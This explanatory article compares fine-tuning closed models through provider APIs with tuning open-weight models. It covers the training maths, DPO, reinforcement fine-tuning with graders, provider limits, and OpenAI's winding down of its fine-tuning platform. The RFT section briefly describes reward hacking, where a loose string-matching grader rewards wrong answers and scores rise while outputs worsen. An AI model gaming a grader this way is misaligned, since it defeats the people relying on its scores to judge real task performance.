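# Fine-tuning through a provider's API and fine-tuning open weights: what each allows and restricts

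## What is fine-tuning, and what does having the weights mean?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Companies and researchers use it to make a general language model follow a house style, sort documents into categories, or handle a specialist field more reliably than it would with written instructions alone. One of the two main routes is to send training data to the company that keeps the model, through a fine-tuning API (an application programming interface that takes data and a few settings and returns access to a tuned model). The other is to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and change them directly. The route determines how much of the model the user can alter and who can apply safeguards against harmful use or behaviour.

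### Weights, tokens and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by tables of weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The model then produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

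The weights are the entries in those tables. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes them as the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons, which training adjusts repeatedly to reduce errors. Whatever the model can do with capital cities comes from the weights, usually from a great many of them at once, and not from a rule written in its code. Most of the open models that Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the smallest of these models fills a file of about 14 gigabytes. In practice, "having the weights" means having such a file and the code to run the model.

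### The loss and the gradient step

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of each target token, summed over the example:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The factor mₜ is normally 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the prompt, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. Thinking Machines, which hosts model training for customers, gives this loss on the *Cross-Entropy* page of its documentation. Suppose a reply has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the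 loss is 0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609, or about 2.41, and two thirds of it comes from the least likely token.

To reduce the loss, the training software works out how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. These rates make up the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls the size of these changes.

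A toy model shows the arithmetic. Its vocabulary has three tokens, and after the prompt "The capital of France is" its internal state is a single number, 2. Each token has one weight, and its score is that weight times 2. The training example gives "Paris" as the right answer, but the model prefers "London". For each score, the gradient is the token's probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for "Paris" and 0 for the others. (The source code of T5X, a library from Google for training language models, contains the same formula, with an optional extra term.) Multiplying by the internal state gives the gradient for the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step looks like this:

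| Token | Weight before | Probability before | Gradient for the weight | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.500 | 0.245 | −1.511 | 0.651 | 0.357 |
| London | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.330 | 0.867 | 0.550 |
| Rome | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.180 | −0.018 | 0.094 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 1.03. A second, similar step raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.465, above "London" at 0.444. "Rome" became slightly more likely in the first step even though its weight fell, because the weight for "London" fell much more. In a real model, such side effects reach further because every prompt uses the same weights. A step that improves one answer can change answers to questions that aren't in the training data.

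A real model also has many layers, and an algorithm called backpropagation carries the gradient back through all of them. Otherwise the procedure is the same, repeated over batches of examples. *Tinker*, Thinking Machines' training service, has separate commands for the two halves of the step. `forward_backward` computes the gradients, and `optim_step` changes the weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and in reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) a grader scores the model's own answers. Both methods also end in gradient steps, but they compute the loss differently from SFT.

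Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of a model's training, uses the same loss as SFT but doesn't mask the prompt. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, a textbook on the later stages of training, says the two stages differ in their data and settings. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times smaller, along with smaller batches. Smaller steps help preserve what the model has already learned, but SFT can still change its behaviour a lot. A model fresh from pretraining may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, because a text containing that question might continue that way. After SFT on instructions and replies, it answers "Paris".

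### Prompting, retrieval and continued pretraining

Prompting changes the text that goes into the model but not its weights. Retrieval also leaves the weights unchanged. It searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Continued pretraining changes the weights, usually all or most of them, by continuing the original next-token training on a large new body of unlabelled text.

OpenAI has described retrieval as a way to extend a model's knowledge and fine-tuning as a way to customise its behaviour. That is a fair rule of thumb, but people also fine-tune to add knowledge. Miller and colleagues found researchers who had used it to teach models Chinese vocabulary and college-level science. The distinction between fine-tuning and continued pretraining is also loose. No particular amount of data separates the two, and Miller and colleagues had to rely mostly on what each paper called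 its own method.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model's weights stay with its developer or the developer's cloud partners. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if everything else about it is private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" in the same way, and adds that a release is irreversible because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats openness as a spectrum that runs from systems for a company's internal use only to full releases of weights, data and code, with several degrees in between.

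"Open source" is a stricter label, and people often misapply it to open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition. It calls for four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make these practical, the developer must release three things:

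- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement lets developers withhold training data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it fully. The OSI definition is therefore more lenient than Young (2026) suggests in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, which says the definition includes the training data as a key element. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition on existing models passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. OSI presents these results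 as part of drafting the definition, not as certificates.

An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and the training code. In OSI's comparison of the two kinds of release, it also lacks intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). None of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied came with its pretraining data. OpenAI publishes the weights of its two gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It calls the models "open-weight" and notes that some surrounding infrastructure or tooling may remain proprietary.

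Someone fine-tuning a model brings new data and can write new training code, so they do not need the original data and code. Published research does not fit well with OSI's argument that open weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning rather than in-depth improvements". Miller and colleagues analysed 258 uses of open models in papers from 2019 to 2024, all of which needed access to weights. Fine-tuning appeared in 67% of them, but 27% examined the models' internals, 27% compressed the models, and about 8% continued their pretraining. The original data and code matter more for other purposes, because without them an outsider cannot reproduce the model and will struggle to trace a bias to its origin or check whether a test question was in the training set.

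### Three arrangements

With a closed model, the customer never handles the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process on its fine-tuning platform, which the company is now winding down. The customer uploads a file of example conversations and names the base model to be tuned. OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines and returns an identifier that begins with "ft:". The customer includes this identifier in later requests, and OpenAI runs the tuned model.

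Hosted training of open-weight models also begins with an upload or a remote connection, but the user may be able to download the result. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models*, a guide for the university's researchers, describes how the hosted service Together AI trains an open-weight model and provides an adapter, a small set of added parameters that works with the unchanged original weights. The researcher can then run the result on a university cluster. For sensitive or restricted datasets, the guide recommends training on one's own machines, so that the data never has to leave the building.

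| Arrangement | Base weights | Tuned weights | Training code | Serving system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, tuned through its provider | Provider only | Provider only; the customer gets an identifier to call | Provider; the customer supplies data and chooses among the settings on offer | Provider |
| Open-weight model, tuned on a hosted service | Public; the service keeps a copy | The service stores them; the customer can often download them | Varies: the service may run a ready-made job, or the customer may write the loss and training loop while the service runs the machines | The service, or any machine the customer chooses after download |
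| Open-weight model, tuned on one's own machines | Public; the user keeps a copy | User | User, often with open-source tools | User, or a host of the user's choice |

"API or weights" is a poor way to state the choice because the two can overlap, as the middle row shows. Thinking Machines describes Tinker as a training API, and its customers work by sending commands to someone else's computers. But Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains that a customer can save a tuned model to continue training later, call it through interfaces compatible with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, or export the weights to use elsewhere. Many people also use open-weight models only through a host's API. OpenAI runs an API and also publishes gpt-oss, but it neither serves nor tunes gpt-oss through that API, so anyone who wants to adapt the model has to go elsewhere.

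Where the computation runs does not determine who can copy the resulting weights. The training method can also be the same for open and closed models. Microsoft tunes models for customers of its Foundry platform with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an adapter technique that Tinker also uses and that a researcher can run on a single machine. The difference is whether the base model is public. Anyone who holds an adapter for a public model can download the base model and use the two together, while an adapter for a closed model would be useless to a customer who could not also get the original weights.

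Miller and colleagues point out that a developer could in theory give researchers much more control over a closed model through an API, but that worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue discourage it. They sorted the uses of models into eight kinds. Only prompting needed no access to weights. Fine-tuning and examining internals mostly needed it, and the other five, including compressing and combining models, always did. They judged what an API permits by OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offers a fixed set of methods. Tinker lets the customer write the loss function, so by that standard some of the custom fine-tuning in their sample would no longer require a private copy of the weights, though it would still require a model whose developer had released them.

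## What can a customer do through a provider's fine-tuning API?

A customer using a fine-tuning API chooses the training data, a base model, a method and a few settings. OpenAI's service illustrates the steps of a fine-tuning job well, although only existing customers can still start one. Miller and colleagues judged the service more customisable than its competitors.

### From data file to model name

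A job starts with a JSONL file, which is plain text with one record per line in the JSON data format. For SFT, each record contains a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. A company that wants to sort support requests might write this line:

```json
{"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Which team handles a late refund?"}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "Billing"}]}
```

OpenAI requires at least 10 such lines and recommends starting with 50 good examples. It reports improvements from fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. If 50 have no effect, it advises customers to rethink the task or the prompt before collecting more. A larger model can also write the answers, a method called distillation. The customer finds a prompt that works well with a large model such as GPT-4.1, saves the answers that meet its standards, and trains the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on them.

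A record can also hold a longer conversation. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for its Foundry platform, describes an optional weight of 0 or 1 for each of the assistant's messages. A weight of 0 keeps the message in the conversation but leaves it out of the loss, so mₜ is 0 for each of its tokens in the SFT formula given earlier.

After uploading the file, the customer sends a job request that contains the file's identifier. This sample uses settings from OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for such requests:

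```json
{
  "model": "gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14",
  "training_file": "file-train01",
  "validation_file": "file-valid01",
  "suffix": "routing",
  "seed": 42,
  "method": {
    "type": "supervised",
    "supervised": {
      "hyperparameters": {
        "n_epochs": 3,
        "batch_size": 8,
        "learning_rate_multiplier": 0.1
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Only the base model and the training file are required. If the customer leaves out the rest, OpenAI uses supervised training and chooses the three numerical settings. An epoch is one full pass through the training file, and OpenAI accepts between 1 and 50 of them. The batch size, from 1 to 256, is the number of examples in each gradient step. With 400 examples, the sample job would take 50 steps per epoch and 150 in total. The validation file holds examples that the model does not train on. The seed makes the job repeatable in most cases,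 and the suffix becomes part of the finished model's name.

The learning-rate multiplier controls step size less directly. On Foundry, the learning rate for tuning equals the pretraining rate times the multiplier, for which Microsoft suggests trying values between 0.02 and 0.2. The thirtyfold cut for OLMo 2 described earlier corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.033. A customer who doesn't know the pretraining rate can't tell how large the steps are.

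The platform then checks the file, queues the job and trains the model, which can take minutes or hours. OpenAI's sample job on GPT-4.1 nano finished about 15 minutes after the request. During training, the customer can follow the loss and the token accuracy, which is the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly. If the customer supplied a validation file, the platform also reports both figures for those examples. A validation loss that rises while the training loss keeps falling is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model is memorising its examples instead of learning a pattern that works on new ones.

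Checkpoints give some protection against overfitting. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. After a ten-epoch job, the customer can still use the model as it stood after epoch 8 or 9. If overfitting began at epoch 4, all the saved checkpoints are overfitted, and the customer has to run a shorter job.

The finished model's name combines the base model, the organisation, the suffix and a short code, for example `ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:my-company:routing:Ab12Cd34`. The customer uses this name to call the model or to set it as the base for another job. On Foundry, the customer must deploy a tuned model before calling it, and Microsoft charges for hosting by the hour, even if no requests arrive.

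### DPO: training on preferences

Direct preference optimization is useful when people can tell which of two answers is better but would find it hard to write the ideal one. Microsoft says many companies already have such judgements, from user logs or tests comparing two versions of a product. Each record has an input, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. In the example from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the input is a question about the weather in San Francisco, the preferred answer is a forecast with temperatures, and the other is a vague statement that it isn't very cold. OpenAI accepts only one-turn conversations for this method, so a customer cannot use it to compare two ways of handling a long exchange.

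Microsoft (2026) credits the method to a paper by Rafailov, Sharma and others. Its loss for one pair of answers is:

L = − log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer (w for "winning") and y_l is the non-preferred one (l for "losing").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer y after the prompt x.
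- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability from the reference model, a copy that stays as it was before training.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the customer can set.

The expression in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the reference model. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so the expression is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the expression becomes log 2 + log 2, or 1.386. The loss falls only to 0.626 if β is 0.1, but to 0.405 if β is 0.5.

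A low β therefore leaves more loss to remove and pushes the model further from its starting point. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the bracket has to reach about 22.5 when β is 0.1, but only 4.5 when β is 0.5. Microsoft gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. OpenAI accepts values above 0 and up to 2.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two shifts. If the probability of the preferred answer falls to 80% of its original value and that of the other answer falls to 20% of its own, the bracket is again 1.386 and the loss is the same as in the first example, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer people preferred. Supervised training on the preferred answers before DPO may help, because it raises their probability directly. Microsoft recommends this order for datasets whose preferred answers are too far from what the model would normally write.

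The customer controls the pairs, β, the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs. The formula is fixed.

### RFT: training against a grader

In reinforcement fine-tuning the customer supplies prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. The platform has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with the rule and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the data format with a question about the capital of France. In an SFT record, "Paris" would be the assistant's message. In an RFT record, the conversation stops after the user's question and the right answer moves to a separate field for the grader:

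```json
{"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of France?"}], "reference_answer": "Paris"}
```

A simple grader for this record compares the model's output with that field:

```json
{
  "name": "capital-check",
  "type": "string_check",
  "operation": "eq",
  "input": "{{sample.output_text}}",
  "reference": "{{item.reference_answer}}"
}
```

As Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, a string check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The operation `eq` demands an exact match, and `like` only requires the output to contain the reference. Two correct answers then get these scores:

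| Model's answer | Score with `eq` | Score with `like` |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that the platform applies policy-gradient updates to the weights, without giving the exact formula. A common version moves the weights in the direction

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | x)

where yᵢ is the i-th answer to the prompt x, rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average score for that prompt, and ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. With `eq`, the average is 0.5. The first answer gets a factor of +0.5 and the second −0.5, so the model learns to reply with the bare name of the city. With `like`, both factors are 0 and the model learns nothing from this prompt. OpenAI accordingly advises against RFT for a model that already gets the highest possible score, or one that always gets the lowest.

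A poorly chosen grader can also reward wrong answers. If the correct answer is "Paris", then "It is London, not Paris" passes the `like` check. Getting high scores without doing the task is called reward hacking. Microsoft recommends reading outputs throughout training, since scores may rise while the answers get worse. Lucky guesses cause a milder version of the problem. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before the answer.

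Besides checking strings, graders can measure the similarity of two texts, run Python code, get a score from another model, or combine several results. In an example from OpenAI, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a label and an explanation. Half the score depends on the label and half on GPT-4o's rating of the explanation. A correct label with an explanation rated 0.75 earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and the same explanation with a wrong label earns 0.375. Python graders on Foundry run for at most two minutes with 2 GB of memory and no network access, so they can verify a calculation but cannot look anything up online. Microsoft lets customers validate a grader and try it on sample outputs before they pay for training.

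RFT is for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The data format has no place for examples of good reasoning, because the model writes everything after the user's last message. OpenAI explains that the model can explore many possible answers and move towards the ones that score well, instead of memorising one correct answer per example. The update reinforces the reasoning along with the answer that followed it, so the customer has to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to write a worked solution.

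OpenAI may also want to keep the reasoning text from competitors, who could train their own models on it. This is an inference, not a reason given in OpenAI's guide, but the job's metrics show reasoning only as a token count. In Google's supervised tuning, by contrast, a Gemini model learns the task without its "thinking" stage, according to Google Cloud, which advises customers to turn thinking off or set it to the lowest level afterwards.

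Besides the grader, the customer can set the model's reasoning effort, how much computation the platform spends on exploring answers, and how often it evaluates the model. The platform's training reports are more detailed than for SFT. In OpenAI's sample, taken at step 10 of 20, the average reward was 0.42 on training prompts and 0.68 on validation prompts. The model used an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens per training answer, and the step took about 12 minutes. OpenAI calls the validation reward more stable because the validation prompts stay the same from step to step. But the token counts imply that the validation reward here is an average over only 20 answers, compared with about 500 for the training reward.

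OpenAI keeps the three most recent checkpoints from an SFT job and the three with the highest validation rewards from an RFT job. A customer can pause a job, test the model and then resume. Microsoft automatically pauses an RFT job when training and grading have cost $5,000, and sets no further spending limit if the customer resumes it.

### Limits at different providers

Miller and colleagues recorded what OpenAI allowed in June 2025:

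- up to 512 MB of training data, with the option to request more;
- three methods, namely SFT, DPO and RFT;
- control over the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs;
- training loss, validation loss and training token accuracy as the only view of the training process.

OpenAI's current reference still lists the three methods and the three settings, along with β for DPO and additional RFT settings that the 2025 list leaves out. The list of metrics is incomplete for RFT, where customers also see rewards, token counts, grader errors and timings, but these don't reveal the model's internals either. The 512 MB cap is harder to confirm because OpenAI's description of the training file doesn't give a maximum size. The figure comes from the 2025 record, although Microsoft applies the same limit to files on Foundry. For RFT, OpenAI separately limits the training file to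 50,000 examples.

A half-gigabyte cap on training data allows about 500,000 examples of one kilobyte each. Miller and colleagues describe a study that needed only 3,600 examples to show that GPT-3, after learning "A is B" from invented facts, could not infer "B is A". A provider can change the cap at any time, which may be a larger difficulty for researchers than its size. OpenAI had allowed 1 GB earlier in Miller and colleagues' project.

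Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer similar services. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists closed models from Amazon and Anthropic alongside Meta's open-weight Llama models, with different settings for each. The figures for Google in this table are from December 2025.

| Service | Data limits | Settings | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 10 examples for SFT; 512 MB in June 2025; 50,000 training and 1,000 test examples for RFT | Batch size, learning-rate multiplier, epochs; β for DPO; grader, reasoning effort and computation for RFT | Loss and token accuracy; rewards, reasoning-token counts and timings for RFT |
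| Microsoft Foundry | At least 10 examples for SFT; under 512 MB per file | Largely the same as OpenAI's | Loss and token accuracy for training and validation data; rewards and reasoning-token counts for RFT |
| Google, supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 | 1 GB per file; 10 million text examples or 300,000 with other media; 131,072 tokens per example | Include an adapter size of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and also 16 for the two Flash models | Tuning and validation metrics; optional automatic evaluation |
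| Amazon Bedrock | None given in AWS's overview | Depend on the base model | Not covered in AWS's overview |

Google's customers will usually reach the 1 GB file size limit before the limit of 10 million text examples. A 1 GB file can hold that many only if they average no more than 100 bytes each, and the field names and punctuation of a chat record use most of that.

The adapter size is the most unusual entry in the table. It appears to correspond to LoRA's rank, which determines how many trained numbers the adapter contains. Raising it from 1 to 16 makes the adapter 16 times as large and lets it express a more complicated change to the model. Microsoft's guide has no setting for the rank of its LoRA adapters. Google Cloud lets the customer choose the adapter's size but keeps the adapter itself. It stores the tuned model in the region where the job runs, and the customer sends requests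 to it there.

### What the settings leave out, and why

None of the settings above gives customers direct access to the loss function, the choice of layers to train, the gradients, the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), the tokenizer or the tuned weights. Customers can influence the loss somewhat by excluding messages from SFT and writing their own scoring rules for RFT, but they cannot replace DPO's formula with an alternative such as identity preference optimization or Kahneman-Tversky optimization. Miller and colleagues found both alternatives in papers that used open models.

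Without gradients and activations, a customer can see that an answer has changed but cannot trace the change to particular training examples or parts of the model. Customers also can't change the tokenizer, so chemical notation, for example, stays split into the same fragments as in the base model. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints between Azure subscriptions, but this doesn't give them a weights file they can run elsewhere.

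These omissions help explain why most of the fine-tuning and examination of models in Miller and colleagues' sample needed access to weights. The researchers used methods that the API lacked, customised the training or needed more data than the API allowed. Miller and colleagues couldn't always tell whether a study needed weights, because some papers didn't say how much data they had used. A targeted search found eight papers that used OpenAI's fine-tuning API and none that used another closed-model developer's. Even these eight studies ran into limits. In one, researchers trained GPT-3.5 to plan the movements of self-driving cars but couldn't find out how long the model took to respond, so they couldn't say whether it was fast enough for real traffic.

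The providers' guides describe the available settings but don't explain why others are missing. Miller and colleagues infer commercial motives, such as protecting intellectual property. This is plausible, because gradients and activations would help outsiders work out how a closed model operates. Even a LoRA adapter would reveal the dimensions of the layers it modifies, since its matrices have to match them.

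OpenAI says that it screens training data for "product safety reasons" and blocks tuned models that fail its tests. It doesn't say that it withholds the weights for safety, but this is easy to infer, because OpenAI could not block a model that the customer had already downloaded.

Microsoft states that LoRA makes training faster and more affordable. We can infer that a standard adapter also makes serving cheaper, because a provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and combine it with many customers' adapters. A new tokenizer or a changed layer would make such sharing harder. Microsoft's treatment of Llama 4 supports the idea that secrecy isn't the only reason providers limit fine-tuning. Meta has released that model's weights, so Microsoft has no secret to protect. Yet Microsoft offered more settings to customers who tuned Llama 4 on their own allocation of processors than to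 those who used its serverless service, where Microsoft manages the machines.

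## Which closed models can be fine-tuned, and how long does the result last?

A provider keeps the weights of its closed models, so it decides which ones customers can fine-tune and when the tuned versions stop running. As of December 2026, the large providers mostly offer older or smaller models for fine-tuning.

| Provider | Closed models open to tuning | Newer or stronger models, for comparison | When tuned models stop |
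|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for active existing customers only | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 by RFT, with restricted access; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models for existing tuning customers | GPT-5.5 | October 2027 for the older models; no date given for GPT-5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, in preview | Gemini 4 Argon | No date given |
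| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | None since Claude 3 Haiku retired | Claude Opus 5.5 | Already retired |
| Amazon | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro; Nova 2 Lite | Only the Lite text model from the Nova 2 generation is tunable | No date given |

### Availability by provider

The information in OpenAI's row comes partly from two threads on its forum, *Deprecation notice* and *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, where developers name the models they can still fine-tune. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and the tunable version of GPT-4o from August 2024. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, but the company is not adding new models to the fine-tuning platform.

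Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry and sets its own rules for tuning them. In May 2026 it announced RFT for GPT-5 at "gated GA", which means the feature has left preview but customers need Microsoft's approval to use it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Microsoft was already selling GPT-5.5 when it opened GPT-5 to tuning.

Google lets customers tune some Gemini 3 models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, limited access to supervised tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite began on 20 May 2026. A public preview followed on 22 June and added Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reinforcement tuning of 3.5 Flash entered preview on 15 June, and since September customers have been able to set up these jobs in Google's web console and test their reward rules on sample prompts first. Google has since released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and on 13 October it made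 Gemini 4 Argon, which it calls its frontier model, generally available. As of 21 October, it had not announced tuning for any of these four models.

These previews came late for some customers. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum thread from April 2026, a customer was running a production service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the time, Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June, and the customer could not tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it. The customer now has possible replacements, but only from the smaller Flash line.

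The only known way to fine-tune a Claude model is no longer available. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) introduced tuning for the smallest Claude 3 model in July 2024, in AWS's Oregon region. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model reached its end of life in Oregon and most other regions on 10 September 2026. AWS set end dates of 13 and 27 November for the remaining six. AWS doesn't say what happened to tuned copies, but they are probably unavailable too, since they cannot run without the base model. In July, AWS listed no other Claude model as tunable.

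Amazon still lets customers tune its own Nova models in its Northern Virginia region. They can tune three text models from the first generation, including Nova Pro, but only Nova 2 Lite from the second. A customer who wants to tune a Pro model therefore has to use the older generation.

At OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, customers therefore have to choose between prompting a recent, strong model and tuning an older or smaller one. This weakens the case for tuning even where it works well, because the newer model may do the task without tuning.

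### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI began closing its self-serve platform on 7 May 2026, when it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded organisations that had not called a tuned model in the past 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

OpenAI promises to serve existing tuned models until their base model is "deprecated". This wording is confusing because OpenAI also uses "deprecated" for models that have a retirement date but still work. According to its schedule, tuned versions shut down on the same dates as their base models.

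OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 models. By 18 November, none of them remained on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. This implies that the shutdown went ahead, although the list has no explicit confirmation.

The loss of o4-mini appears to have ended RFT on OpenAI's platform, although OpenAI's reference page may still describe RFT jobs. Developers in the discussion of the closure and in *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* report that o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for the method.

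On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining tuned models, which are based on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a model on 6 January, the last day training is allowed, can use it for about eight days.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Its announcement of 14 October gave three months' notice, while GPT-4.1 nano got the full six. OpenAI's schedule doesn't include a reason for the difference.

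OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. It doesn't say whether fine-tuned models qualify or what this would cost.

### OpenAI's reason and developers' guesses

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, and NeuralTrust, in *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?*, both quote its claim that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats". The email adds that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so fewer tasks require fine-tuning. Sawers notes that only a year earlier, OpenAI had compared a standard GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

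The explanation is plausible for customers who used tuning to enforce a format or a house style, since a better model may need only a clear instruction. It is less convincing for the general fall in demand. The models open to tuning were getting older, which gave customers more reason to prompt a new model instead, even if tuning would have improved the new model too. Other providers were also expanding their services. Microsoft made RFT on o4-mini cheaper and available in more regions in April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI announced that it was closing its service.

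Developers have proposed other motives. One participant in OpenAI's forum suspects a shortage of processors and expects fine-tuning to return when OpenAI has more. Another, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wonders if the company wants to save money. Neither offers evidence, but both ideas are compatible with the email, because a service with few users is an obvious place to cut costs.

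Two specialists whom Sawers quotes focus on customers instead. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, thinks fine-tuning works but requires too much time and money from vendors and users compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss works at Arize, which makes monitoring software for AI systems. He thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. If Voss is right, a simple self-serve platform has lost both the customers who no longer tune models and those who need more control than OpenAI's settings gave them.

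### Moving a tuned GPT-4.1 nano model

Suppose a firm used the support-routing model from the previous section, a GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 400 examples. OpenAI announced its retirement on 22 April 2026, and requests using the model's name began to fail on 23 October.

The firm keeps everything it stored outside OpenAI's platform, including the training and validation files, any grader definitions and Python code, and its logs of past requests and answers. The logs may be more useful than the original training file because they show what customers ask. OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, where customers could store and run tests of their models. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI set 30 November as the shutdown date. It recommends moving the tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

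The firm loses the tuned weights and the saved checkpoints. OpenAI advises customers to run the same representative requests through both models before they switch, which is possible only while the old one still works. A firm that waited until November can compare a new model only with answers it had already recorded from the old one.

It then has four options:

| Option | What it involves | How long it lasts |
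|---|---|---|
| Prompt a newer OpenAI model | Write instructions and examples to replace the training, then test them | Until that model retires |
| Tune GPT-4.1 mini at OpenAI | Reuse the training file on a larger model | Until 14 January 2027, 83 days after the old model stopped |
| Tune GPT-4.1 nano on Foundry | Train again from the same data | Until 14 October 2027, if the firm was already an eligible customer |
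| Tune an open-weight model | Convert the data, choose a model and find somewhere to run it | As long as the firm keeps the weights and can run them |

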